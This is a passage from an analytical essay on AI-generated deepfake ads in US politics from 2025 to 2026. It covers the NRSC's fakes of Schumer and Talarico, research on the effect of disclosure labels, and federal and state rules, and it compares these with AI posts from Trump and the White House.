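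They were right about what came next. A year later, Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, described ads that no longer relied on real quotations. An ad from Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, showed a synthetic Josh Shapiro, the state's Democratic governor, boasting about fast-tracking data centres after taking political contributions. In Michigan, a political action committee called Front Line Action showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a card that read "Death to America". The group defended the ad as "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in reporting about him and his associates. "Grounded in" is a far looser standard than "own words", because almost any invented scene can be linked to something real.

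It is less clear whether the NRSC's ad caused any of this. Trump had posted a fake video of Schumer speaking invented, obscene lines on the eve of the shutdown, and Collins cited the White House as his model. If later ad makers had kept to real quotations, the Schumer ad might have set a stricter standard than the one that took hold.

### Captions, actors, cartoons and deepfakes

Defenders of the ad can reply that campaigns have always dramatised quotations. Gizmodo described the usual method as a scary voice reading the words aloud while they appear on screen in red. Nobody thinks the politician sounded like that or calls the ad a fake, so defenders can argue that the NRSC should not have to present a damning quotation neutrally.

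It shouldn't, and the reply is a good one against anyone who objects to dramatisation itself. Comparing the same six words in four formats makes it easier to judge how far the reply also defends a deepfake.

| Format | Where the tone comes from | What a viewer could wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Text over a photograph | The choice of photograph, colour and music | That the six words were Schumer's whole answer |
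| An actor reading | The actor | The same; few would take the actor's delivery for Schumer's |
| A cartoon Schumer | The artist and the voice actor | The same; the drawing is plainly somebody's opinion of him |
| A deepfake | The NRSC, using Schumer's face and voice | The same, and also that he said it to a camera, twice, and grinned |

The clipped quotation is equally misleading in every row, so it isn't an argument against AI in particular. Viewers know that an actor's sneer comes from the campaign, but a deepfake puts the campaign's sneer on the politician's own face, and viewers may take it as evidence about the politician.

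These categories overlap. A gifted impressionist on the radio could mislead listeners as much as a cloned voice, and an obviously artificial deepfake works more or less like a cartoon. So the strength of the objection depends on how real the ad looked. Gizmodo's reviewer thought experienced internet users probably wouldn't mistake it for a television clip or a reporter's phone video, though older Facebook users might. NPR's reporters found it more convincing than earlier AI videos of Schumer, which they called easy to spot as inauthentic. The surrounding footage must have made the fake more convincing, since viewers who saw a real food bank line and the real Ted Cruz would expect a real Schumer.

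I have to judge the ad by what it showed, and on that basis I think the dramatisation defence covers the narrator, the repetition and the ominous editing, but not Schumer's AI-generated face.

### Did the Halloween ads reuse the clip?

At the end of October the NRSC announced digital ads that reused the quotation in a slightly different form. The ads were for Georgia, Iowa, Ohio, Maine, Michigan, Minnesota, New Hampshire and North Carolina. In them the NRSC blamed local Democrats for the shutdown, as SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, was about to run out of money. The scripts are nearly identical. In the Michigan version, which the NRSC (2025) aimed at Haley Stevens, Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, a narrator says that Washington has gone dark because Schumer and Michigan Democrats "want it shut down." Then Schumer says, "It gets better for us."

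Punchbowl never published that sentence. An editor couldn't have made it just by trimming the October clip either, because cutting "Every day" leaves "gets better for us", without the "It". The transcript names the speaker as "Schumer", while the release for the earlier ad called him "AI-Chuck Schumer". The Michigan release doesn't mention AI. The NRSC also published the line without an AI notice in its Maine script, and the Georgia, Iowa and Ohio scripts match.

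If the committee reused the clip, the transcriber may have misheard a shortened version. If not, the committee may have generated a new line or found similar real footage, perhaps about another subject.

Synthetic audio seems the most likely explanation, because the background notes under each script cite only the Punchbowl quotation to support the line. No recording of that quotation is public, so a voice speaking it would have to be artificial or an impression. But nobody has confirmed this, and the transcripts alone don't show whether the Michigan ad contains the October clip.

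If the line was newly synthesised, the committee changed the words as well as the delivery, and "own words" would no longer be strictly true. The change is small, but in the new script "it" seems to refer to the shutdown itself, which brings the sentence closer to what Republicans said Schumer meant. The NRSC was more careful in the notes, where it gave the quotation as "Every day gets better for [Democrats]". The brackets show that it understood who "us" was.

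### The Talarico ad

The same defence was harder to sustain for the deepfake of James Talarico on 11 March 2026. It runs for 85 seconds, nearly three times as long as the Schumer ad, and a synthetic Talarico talks to the camera for most of that time. He reads one post from 2013, in which Talarico recalled attending a Planned Parenthood march as a teenager, and several from 2021, about radicalised white men as a terrorist threat, pronouns on his office's business cards, and his belief that God is non-binary. PolitiFact confirmed that Talarico wrote the posts and that the footage is fake.

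The Washington Examiner presented the Talarico ad as a repeat of the Schumer technique. But Schumer had spoken his sentence to somebody, while Talarico had typed his, so the NRSC had no original delivery to recreate.

The bigger change is in the script, which adds invented remarks between the posts. Besides "So true, so true" and the line about being a preacher, the synthetic Talarico says "Oh I love this one too!" and "Oh this one is touching." The transcript doesn't mark where a post stops and a comment begins. A listener who hadn't read the originals couldn't tell whether "There but for the grace of God go I" was Talarico's line or the NRSC's.

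A source familiar with the committee's thinking gave Dale the usual answer, saying "These are Talarico’s real words" and that all the NRSC had done was "visualize them for voters using a modern tool". When asked about the added remarks, the source had no comment. Rodriguez said that Democrats were "panicking after hearing James Talarico’s own words."

"Best for last!" is probably harmless comic patter of the kind any performer adds to a dramatic reading, but the expressions of approval are not harmless, because voters might reasonably ask whether the candidate still stands by the posts. Most were about five years old, and one was about thirteen. He might defend them, qualify them or regret them. The ad shows him still delighted with every one, and the NRSC had no statement from him to base that on.

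Farid told Dale that seeing a candidate read his posts "lands differently" from reading them, and could reasonably count as deceptive even if the posts were genuine. This is debatable for the verbatim parts, since the narrator does announce a performance. The synthetic Talarico quotes one post more accurately than the NRSC does. He reads it as written, "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country", but a second voice then repeats only "White men". The NRSC's release also left out "radicalized", accusing him of calling "white men" the greatest threat. It also accused him of advocating open borders, which none of the posts in the transcript mentions.

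In its replies, Talarico's campaign did not dispute the posts. JT Ennis, a spokesperson, called them "stale attacks" in the Examiner and told Dale that Republicans were "making deepfake AI videos to mislead Texans".

The NRSC used the format again in April 2026 against Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for Senate in Maine. The Bangor Daily News (2026) reported that the ad shows a shirtless, AI-generated Platner reading out Reddit posts from 10 to 15 years earlier that the real Platner has said he regrets.

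## How the ads were labelled and what the rules required

The NRSC defends its deepfakes by pointing to their labels, but the labels are easy to miss. Experiments suggest that a deepfake influences many people even after they have read a much larger warning.

### The labels, ad by ad

In the Schumer ad, the NRSC put a small transparent watermark in the bottom right-hand corner of the synthetic footage. It consisted of the committee's logo and the words "AI GENERATED", according to the NPR report that WUFT carried. On YouTube, a notice outside the picture was headed "Altered or synthetic content" and read "Sound or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated." The NRSC also disclosed the use of AI in its press release and mentioned the disclaimer in the video.

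A notice in a press release reaches reporters but few voters. YouTube's notice appears on the video's YouTube page, so it is lost when somebody downloads the video and posts it elsewhere. The watermark stays on the video unless somebody crops it out, but it is the hardest of the three notices to see.

By Dale's timing, the Talarico ad showed "AI GENERATED" in small text for about three seconds near the start, then in fainter, even smaller text for more than a minute while the synthetic Talarico spoke. The slightly larger, darker version returned for the last five seconds, so the NRSC showed its more legible label for about eight of the ad's 85 seconds.

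The narrator's phrase "dramatic reading" is harder to miss than grey type. But people often give dramatic readings of their own writing, so a viewer could easily think Talarico had agreed to perform his old posts as a joke.

"Team Ossoff" had a small disclaimer at the bottom of the video and another in the release. The record is less complete for the ads about Janet Mills. The NRSC's release for "No Thanks, Janet" disclosed that AI had generated part of the ad but didn't mention a disclaimer in the video, whereas the NRSC did mention one for the later Schumer and Talarico ads. It may have started labelling the videos themselves only when it started copying politicians' faces, though an omission from one release is weak evidence for that. Its release for the "estrogen kit" ad about Mills had no AI notice.

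None of the known labels identified which part of an ad was synthetic. In the Talarico ad, the same two-word label applied to both posts he had written and remarks the NRSC had made up.

### Whether viewers notice

Hany Farid told NPR that the Schumer disclaimer was not "particularly clear or obvious", especially to people scrolling through their feeds. He told Dale that he hadn't noticed the disclaimer on the Talarico video when he first watched it. Farid analyses manipulated media for a living, so most voters would presumably be no more likely to notice it. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told Prager that the mark was "all but invisible" and seemed more like an admission of wrongdoing than an attempt at transparency.

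Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, was more approving. She told Dale that the label reflected where norms were heading. She thought campaigns were starting to treat synthetic media as something they could use openly, rather than covertly, "as long as viewers are told what they're seeing."

Political consultants seem to agree that campaigns should disclose their use of AI in ads. In survey figures published in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 68% of Republican consultants and 56% of Democratic consultants called an ad made entirely with AI ethical if the use of AI was disclosed. Without disclosure, the figures were 20% and 11%.

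In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. They examined 505 X posts with images that an AI detector had flagged, and found no disclosure from the candidate or X on any of them.

That result overstates the problem because the detector sometimes flags genuine images. When the researchers tested it on 340 images, half of them AI-generated, it wrongly flagged roughly one in ten of the genuine ones, or 5.2% of the whole sample. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaigns' images, so many of the 505 may have been ordinary pictures that needed no label, though it is unlikely that all of them were. The study did not include the NRSC, which discloses more than many candidates do.

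The NRSC also has a reason to keep its labels small. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) tested two versions of a mock mayoral ad, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Some respondents saw a disclaimer and some did not, and they recorded their reactions moment by moment. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, approval dropped sharply as soon as the disclaimer appeared, even on the version with no AI in it. Larger type reduced trust, while many viewers missed smaller type. Consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimers are harmful, but if they are right, a campaign that uses faint lettering gets credit for disclosing and avoids most of the damage.

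### How the Ossoff label disappeared

A label can also be left out when someone else describes the ad. In the Newsmax story about "Team Ossoff", Thomas never mentioned AI. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's columnist wrote that it took "just one stop on the internet" for the truth about the ad to disappear.

The NRSC then republished the Newsmax story on its own website. The story left out the use of AI, which the committee had disclosed in its own release. The headline on the NRSC's site differs from the one the columnist quoted, perhaps because an editor changed it, but neither mentions AI.

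The omission probably misled few people about anything important. People who only read the article didn't see the synthetic sportscasters, and Thomas's reporting on the criminal cases did not depend on AI. Such an omission would matter much more if an ad recreated a quotation, because readers could think that a video of the remark existed. The Washington Examiner avoided this in the Talarico case by calling the video a deepfake and mentioning the watermark.

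### Whether a label changes what people believe

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, reported the experiments closest to this problem. Participants watched a video of a fictional person confessing. In two experiments, a local official seemed to admit, in secretly filmed footage, that he had taken a bribe. In another, a vegan influencer admitted eating meat. Before the video, some participants read a warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", followed by an explanation of the term. In the bribery experiments, a control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

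The table shows how many people thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe, 175 people | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2: bribe, 275 people | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3: eating meat, 223 people | 87.5% | 56.0% | Not tested |

The warning helped, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the fake. Some of them didn't believe the warning, but that doesn't fully explain the result. In the first experiment, 52 of the warned participants accepted that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that the official was guilty.

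These experiments are weakened by the fact that the people shown were fictional and participants had almost nothing except the video to go on. Some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge, which Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledged they could not rule out. The groups were also small, with 34 to 75 people receiving the specific warning in each experiment.

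Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, addressed the problem of size and, in part, the lack of other evidence. They recruited 1,250 people in Britain, who read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning made viewers less inclined to think the politician guilty, but still more inclined than people who had seen no video. The case was still fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky were among the researchers, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

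The NRSC's labels are much weaker than these warnings, which people read as full sentences before the video began. But the words in its recreated quotations are real, unlike those in the confessions, so viewers need to discount only the grin and the delivery. None of these experiments tested whether people can ignore a fake face while still taking the real words into account.

A label might even make viewers doubt the parts of an ad that are true. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people trusted headlines labelled "AI-generated" less, even if the headlines were true, because they assumed that AI had fabricated the entire story. Similarly, a viewer who notices "AI GENERATED" beside Schumer may conclude that he never said the line. A better label would state that he said it to a print reporter and that the NRSC made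 the video.

A label's wording affected how much people believed a post in experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI images. In the first experiment, a label stating that AI had generated the image reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, while a label calling the image manipulated reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead reduced belief by 0.34. Labels that only mentioned AI did little to change whether people said they would share or like the post.

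Labels seem to have less effect on written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that 94.6% of participants believed the labels on policy messages, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested a news article about a proposed policy on 3,861 people. A label made the article seem less accurate but had few other effects. These results are a poor guide to deepfakes, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, while a video is supposed to be evidence that something happened.

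An older study from New York University tested labels on political ads. Scott Brennen's team showed people ads for invented candidates in county races, with the label Michigan required, the label Florida required, or no label. The sample was about a thousand people, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Brennen said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the effects were small, partly because many viewers never noticed the labels. In attack ads, a label lowered people's opinion of the attacker but did not improve their opinion of the candidate under attack.

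So even a label that worked perfectly might not repair the damage to Schumer or Talarico. The penalty may not worry the NRSC much. The attackers in Brennen's study were candidates, but the NRSC does not run for office, and it is unclear whether voters would blame the Republican who benefits from its ads.

### Federal and state rules

No federal law required the NRSC to label any of these ads. In 2024, Senator Lisa Murkowski's office announced a bill to require disclaimers on ads substantially generated by AI, with an exception for minor edits such as cropping (*Murkowski, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Require Transparency in Political Ads*). Congress did not pass it.

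The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, had also declined to act. Public Citizen petitioned it in 2023 for a rule on deepfakes, but the commissioners voted on 19 September 2024 not to begin writing one, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, by the consultants' association AAPC, records the vote as 3 to 1 with two abstentions.

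The commissioners instead adopted an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads existing law. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* quotes the commissioners as calling the law against "fraudulent misrepresentation" a "technology neutral" one, meaning that it applies whether or not the fraud involves AI. The rule created no new duties and did not bind even the commission.

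The older ban on fraudulent misrepresentation fits the NRSC's ads poorly. It stops candidates and their agents from purporting to speak, write or act for another candidate or party in a damaging way, but the NRSC is a party committee and put its own logo on the fakes. Public Citizen wants the FEC to treat deceptive AI as fraudulent misrepresentation. That reading is plausible, since an ad that shows Talarico's own face speaking fairly literally speaks for him, but the commission had not adopted it.

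States had done more. By the end of 2025, Gueorguieva and colleagues counted 26 with laws that prohibited deceptive AI content in elections or required its disclosure. Nearly all the disclosure laws covered only "materially deceptive" content, and most applied for only 30 to 120 days before an election. The NRSC's best-known ads fell outside them:

- Schumer was not on the ballot, and the 2026 election was more than a year away when the ad appeared.
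- Georgia had no such law when the NRSC released "Team Ossoff". The Journal-Constitution's columnist was urging legislators to pass one.
- Texas has one of the strictest laws in the country, with up to a year in jail, but it applies only in the 30 days before an election. The NRSC released the Talarico ad almost eight months before the general election.

Even in the 30 days before an election, Texas prosecutors would have to show that somebody made the video "with the intent to deceive". The NRSC could cite its label as evidence against that intent, so the label could be quite valuable in court even though it is nearly useless to a person scrolling on a phone.

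Maine had no AI disclosure law when the NRSC made its 2025 ads about Mills, but she signed one in March 2026. The NRSC's April ad with an AI-generated Graham Platner had a disclosure in its lower right corner, according to the Bangor Daily News. The committee already included disclosures in its AI ads, so the law may not have changed what it did.

Federal law had changed little by December 2026. In June, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that disclosure was still voluntary under federal law and that Democrats wanted to require it if they won Congress. In September, Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* called federal legislation "essentially nonexistent". In October, Representative Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, proposed a bill that would require altered video or audio of candidates to include either the words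 "AI Disclaimer" or an "AI" symbol similar to a copyright mark.

The symbol looks like the weaker option. Winslow, in *Study*, reported on a test of labels in commercial video ads. Although 42% of respondents preferred the symbol, it did the least to make them aware of the AI.

The effect of the state laws is also uncertain. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall difference in how much AI content candidates used once their state had a law, although candidates for federal office used slightly less. This only partly tests the laws, because most of them restrict deceptive content, not AI in general. The researchers also noted a lack of litigation to settle which uses the laws cover. New York may provide a case, since Democrats there asked election officials to investigate an AI ad from the Republican campaign for governor that allegedly lacked the required label.

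### What X and YouTube required

Since 2024, YouTube has required uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic footage, which leads to notices like the one on the Schumer ad. X had a looser rule against deceptively sharing synthetic media that was likely to cause harm, and the company decided what counted as deceptive or harmful. NPR described a platform notice on YouTube but none on X.

Platform AI labels on paid ads are hard to find, even for people looking for them. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes searching Meta's and Google's ad archives by hand for a small grey line reading "digitally created". The platforms left the AI labels out of the ad data available for export.

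In March 2026, YouTube announced a trial of a tool to help candidates find videos that use AI copies of them. Tiffany Hsu, a New York Times reporter, discussed it with Glueck in the interview *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. The tool could help a school board candidate who has no staff to monitor the internet, but Talarico did not need it to find the NRSC's ad, which the committee had published under its own name.

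### The free-speech objection

Opponents of these laws argue that the First Amendment protects political speech most strongly, even when it is rude or unfair, and that the government should not decide which ads are deceptive. The Maine Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, called Maine's law a threat to free speech and said the state could already deal with "genuinely deceptive political conduct". In his Senate testimony, Chilson argued that AI is so hard to define, and so common in editing software, that a broad law would cover most political ads, and viewers would learn nothing from a label that appeared on nearly all of them.

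A legislature could fix the definition problem by requiring labels only on deepfakes, which would cover the Schumer and Talarico ads but not colour correction. The appeal to existing law is less convincing for these ads, because a defamation claim generally needs a false statement of fact, and most of what the synthetic Talarico read out was faithful to his posts.

A federal judge accepted much of the free-speech objection in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Christopher Kohls had made a parody ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and he challenged a California law that restricted deceptive election content and required labels on parody. Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He objected partly to the size of the label. The law required text at least as large as the largest other text in the video, which in Kohls's ad would have filled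 the screen and obscured the joke.

The NRSC's label is too faint for Farid to notice. A law requiring one legible line on a realistic fake of a candidate would fix that, and it would be much easier to defend than the California law Mendez rejected, which required a label so big that it left no room for the speech. His decision does not bind courts in other states, and the Schumer ad, which the NRSC presented as showing voters what Schumer really thought, would have a weaker claim to be parody than Kohls's video.

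## AI videos shared by Donald Trump and the White House

Donald Trump posted a fake video of Schumer 18 days before the NRSC did. On 29 September 2025, with a shutdown approaching, Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, met Trump at the White House. A few hours later, Trump posted a doctored clip of the two men on Truth Social, the social media platform he founded. The clip showed Jeffries with an added sombrero and moustache and used an AI version of Schumer's voice, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jeffries’s criticism of Trump’s AI video sparks another video*.

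The fake Schumer says "Nobody likes Democrats anymore" and blames the party's "woke trans bulls***". Maher reported in *Trump posts racist, AI-generated video of Schumer and Jeffries* that the fake Schumer also argues for giving undocumented immigrants free health care, because minority voters hate Democrats and the party could use the votes. Mariachi music plays in the background.

The NRSC's own Schumer ad included a similar accusation about health care, but the real Ted Cruz made it, so viewers could weigh it as a Republican's claim about Democrats. Trump's video shows an invented confession in which Schumer seems to admit the accusation is true and explain the motive.

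Jeffries called the video "racist and fake" and told Trump to "say it to my face" next time, according to TheWrap's *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump's 'Racist and Fake' AI Clip*. Trump responded by posting a second video of him. Vice President JD Vance said he found the first video funny. "The president's joking, and we're having a good time," he said, according to NOTUS's *Trump Posts Bizarre AI Video of Himself Bombing 'No Kings' Protesters*. In February 2026, when Jeffries denounced a Trump post about Barack and Michelle Obama as bigotry, The Boston Globe (2026) cited the sombrero video as an earlier case of Trump posting racist content.

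### From papal robes to a fighter jet

In *The AI president*, Tuquero (2025) counted 36 posts with AI content on Trump's Truth Social account between his inauguration in January 2025 and late October. Twelve of them degraded his opponents. Most of the rest flattered Trump or his administration, unlike the NRSC's attack ads. The White House account on X had posted at least 14 AI items.

Some of the early videos were plain fantasy, such as one of a rebuilt Gaza where money falls from the sky and buildings bear Trump's name in gold. On 2 May 2025, less than two weeks after Pope Francis died, Trump's account and the White House account both posted an AI image of Trump in papal robes. When a reporter mentioned that some Catholics had objected, Trump replied, "They can't take a joke?" He then said that he had nothing to do with the image and that somebody else had made it "in fun". Since then,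 Trump and his aides have continued to defend such posts by saying that they were jokes or that they came from elsewhere.

Neither answer fits every post equally well. On 20 July, Trump shared a video in which law enforcement agents drag and handcuff Barack Obama while Trump looks on, smiling. The scene is invented, like the NRSC's estrogen kit, but Trump runs the government whose agents appear to be making the arrest. On 2 October, the second day of the shutdown, he posted a video showing his budget director, Russ Vought, as the Grim Reaper. Nobody would take the costume literally, but Vought's office had told agencies to draft plans for permanent job cuts.

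In the oddest case, Trump shared a fake video of himself. In late September he posted, and later deleted, an imitation Fox News segment in which he appears to promote "medbeds", beds that a conspiracy theory claims can cure diseases. When a reporter asked what he had meant by it, Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, said that "he likes to repost things that he sees other people post". That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the president passed on a false medical promise in his own name. Sick people who believed the segment had more at stake than anyone who believed the sombrero video.

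Trump posted his video about the "No Kings" protests on the evening of Saturday 18 October, the day after the NRSC released its Schumer ad. Nearly seven million people had joined rallies against what they considered Trump's abuse of power. The video shows him in a crown, flying a jet marked "KING TRUMP" and dumping brown sludge on a crowd. Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025) reports that a watermark credited another X account, @XERIAS_X. Trump then reshared a fake video that Vance had posted earlier, in which prominent Democrats bow to him. The White House account added a picture of Trump and Vance in crowns beside Schumer and Jeffries in sombreros.

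House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the jet video as satire. The singer Kenny Loggins objected to the use of his song "Danger Zone", and the White House replied, "I FEEL THE NEED FOR SPEED", according to Fortune's *White House responds to Kenny Loggins’ demand it stop using ‘Danger Zone’* (2025).

None of these reports mentions a disclosure label on any of the posts. The watermark on the jet video identifies the account it came from but doesn't disclose that AI made it, though nearly all viewers could tell. By late March 2026, the White House had shared "scores" of AI-generated videos and gaming-inspired memes, some promoting the war with Iran, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

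### The photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

Calling a post a joke works as a defence of the video of a fighter jet full of sludge, but works very badly for a photograph that the White House posted on 22 January 2026.

That morning federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP. She had taken part in a protest that disrupted a service at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where an official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is also a pastor. At 10:21 Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong had a neutral expression. At 10:54 the White House account posted the same photograph, altered to show her sobbing. The Associated Press' *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* (2026) matched the position of an agent's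 badge and the lights shining through a curtain in both images, which ruled out the possibility that they were taken at different moments.

Levy Armstrong's husband also filmed the arrest. His video runs for more than seven minutes, and she never appears to cry in it, according to *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026). In the video, she asks an agent why he is recording her. He assures her that the footage won't go on Twitter and adds, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

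It isn't certain that AI produced the tears. Google hides a digital marker in images made with its AI tools, and when The Intercept first ran the picture through Google's detector for *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), the result was positive. A later test indicated that the image was authentic, and Google could not explain the discrepancy. AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears*, left open whether the editor had used AI or ordinary photo software. The picture misrepresents the woman's face either way, but the uncertainty matters for a count of AI fakes, which should list the photograph as unconfirmed.

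It is also uncertain who edited the image. The Intercept ran image searches and found no copy online from before the White House's post, which appeared only about half an hour after Noem's original. The obvious guess is that someone in the White House communications office edited it.

The White House didn't deny the change. Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, attacked people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes" and wrote, "The memes will continue." David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell, said that calling the picture a meme looked like an attempt to present it as a joke, like the earlier cartoons, and so shield the White House from criticism (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*).

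A fake works as a joke only if the audience knows it is fake. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* pointed out that the picture had no watermark and that the change is noticeable only when the two versions are compared. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who praised the White House's social media team, more or less conceded the problem. He told Huamani that "terminally online" people would recognize a meme at once, while grandparents might not understand it and would ask their families about it "because it looks real".

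The White House presumably added the tears to change how people saw Levy Armstrong. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that they made her look "weak and scared", which some people might read as guilt. She faced federal charges, and the caption accused her of "orchestrating church riots" before any jury had heard the case. A defender could say that the false belief is a small one, since she really was under arrest and whether she cried has no bearing on the charges. Ron Kuby, another defence lawyer, doubted that a judge would do much about the picture and thought the prosecution itself was the real outrage. Levy Armstrong's own lawyer, Jordan Kushner, did cite the picture in court. The New Republic's *White House’s AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court* quotes his filing as accusing the administration of "nakedly obvious bad faith".

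The White House also lost some credibility on other subjects because of the photograph. That week Trump had shown reporters pictures of ICE detainees, and when NOTUS asked about image editing, a spokesperson had to specify that those pictures "were not digitally altered". Hany Farid had warned NPR after the Schumer ad that leaders who post deceptive deepfakes give the public good reason to doubt their real content.

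### Set against the NRSC's ads

The table compares four of these posts with the NRSC's two best-known deepfakes.

| Item | Were the words real? | How believable? | AI label | Who posted it | Made or passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sombrero video | No | Easy to spot as fake | None reported | Trump's own account, then White House accounts | Maker unknown |
| "No Kings" jet | No speech reported | Not at all | None reported | Trump's own account | Apparently passed on |
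| Medbed segment | No | Imitates a news report | None reported | Trump's own account | Apparently passed on |
| Crying photograph | No speech | Hard to detect without the original | None | White House account | Probably made in-house |
| NRSC's Schumer ad | Yes, but clipped | Fairly believable | Yes, faint | Party committee | Made for the NRSC |
| NRSC's Talarico ad | Mostly, with added remarks | Very believable | Yes, faint | Party committee | Made for the NRSC |

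The NRSC's ads were better than Trump's posts in their wording and labeling. They usually started from something the target had said or written, and they disclosed the use of AI, though barely. But they were easier to mistake for real footage than most of Trump's posts, as the NPR report on WUFT noted of the two fake Schumers.

These points can't simply be added up, because a label matters more when the fake is more convincing. Nobody needed a label on the jet video. The NRSC's deepfakes did need one, but their labels were poor. The crying photograph had no label, although it needed one more than anything else in the table.

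The account that posts a video matters for a similar reason. People expect a party committee to attack its opponents and can discount its posts. The White House account has a grey tick that X reserves for governments, and some people still go to it for information. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, told Huamani that a government has a responsibility to be accurate and that posts like this one erode trust in it. Trump's Truth Social account falls somewhere between the two, because it is his own account but he is the president. The sombrero video also moved from there to White House accounts.

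Trump and Leavitt suggest that sharing a fake is excusable if someone else made it, but that is a weaker excuse than they imply. The person behind @XERIAS_X may have made the jet video, but Trump chose to share it with his audience. If the White House made the photograph, the excuse doesn't apply to it.

The Schumer ad looks more respectable than the photograph because it carried a label and used a real quotation. But both started with a genuine source (an interview, an arrest) and changed how the person seemed to feel about it. The NRSC made Schumer grin as if he enjoyed the shutdown, and the White House added tears to Levy Armstrong's face as if she had broken down. Anyone could compare the altered photograph with the original, which Noem had posted half an hour earlier, but there is no recording against which to check Schumer's grin.

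### Mike Collins's fake Ossoff

On Monday 10 November 2025, as the shutdown was ending, Mike Collins's campaign in the Republican primary for Jon Ossoff's Senate seat released a deepfake of Ossoff. It went further than the NRSC had by inventing his words too.

The campaign animated Ossoff's official Senate portrait and gave it an AI copy of his voice. The fake Ossoff says, "I just voted to keep the government shut down." After the joke about farms on Instagram, he says that people who rely on federal food assistance aren't at his New York or California fundraisers, "so who cares?"

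The opening line is a hostile description of a real vote. AccessWDUN's *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown* reported that Ossoff was not among the eight Democratic senators who broke with their party to reopen the government. It also gave his reason, that health insurance premiums were about to double for 1.4 million Georgians. A critic could fairly say that he had put premiums ahead of food assistance, but Collins invented the contempt for farmers and poor people.

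At least one viewer seems to have believed the video. A columnist wrote in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025) that a friend had called her, incredulous at what Ossoff was saying. The video had a small AI disclaimer, but on a phone the caption covered it until the viewer opened the video full-screen and tapped again. Charles Bullock, a political scientist at the University of Georgia, told WSB-TV (2025) that such an ad could confirm some voters' view of a politician as a "scoundrel" by letting them "hear it come out of his own mouth".

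Collins's campaign presented the ad as a way around "lopsided legacy media coverage". The newspaper then asked the leading Senate candidates to promise not to use deepfakes that show opponents saying things they never said. Only Ossoff agreed outright, according to its report *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025). Collins's campaign said it would keep using "all methods permissible under the law".

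Some Republicans also disliked the ad. The campaign of Derek Dooley, a rival in the primary, mocked Collins for "shooting himself in the foot". A conservative radio host called him a "dirtbag" on air, according to *Voters back AI rules as campaigns’ fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Two state legislators who had endorsed Collins also sponsored a bill to criminalise deceptive campaign deepfakes. It would have required clear disclosure and banned AI videos in the 60 days before an election. The bill might not have covered Collins's ad, which had a disclaimer of sorts and appeared a year before the election.

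### Whether the White House set the example

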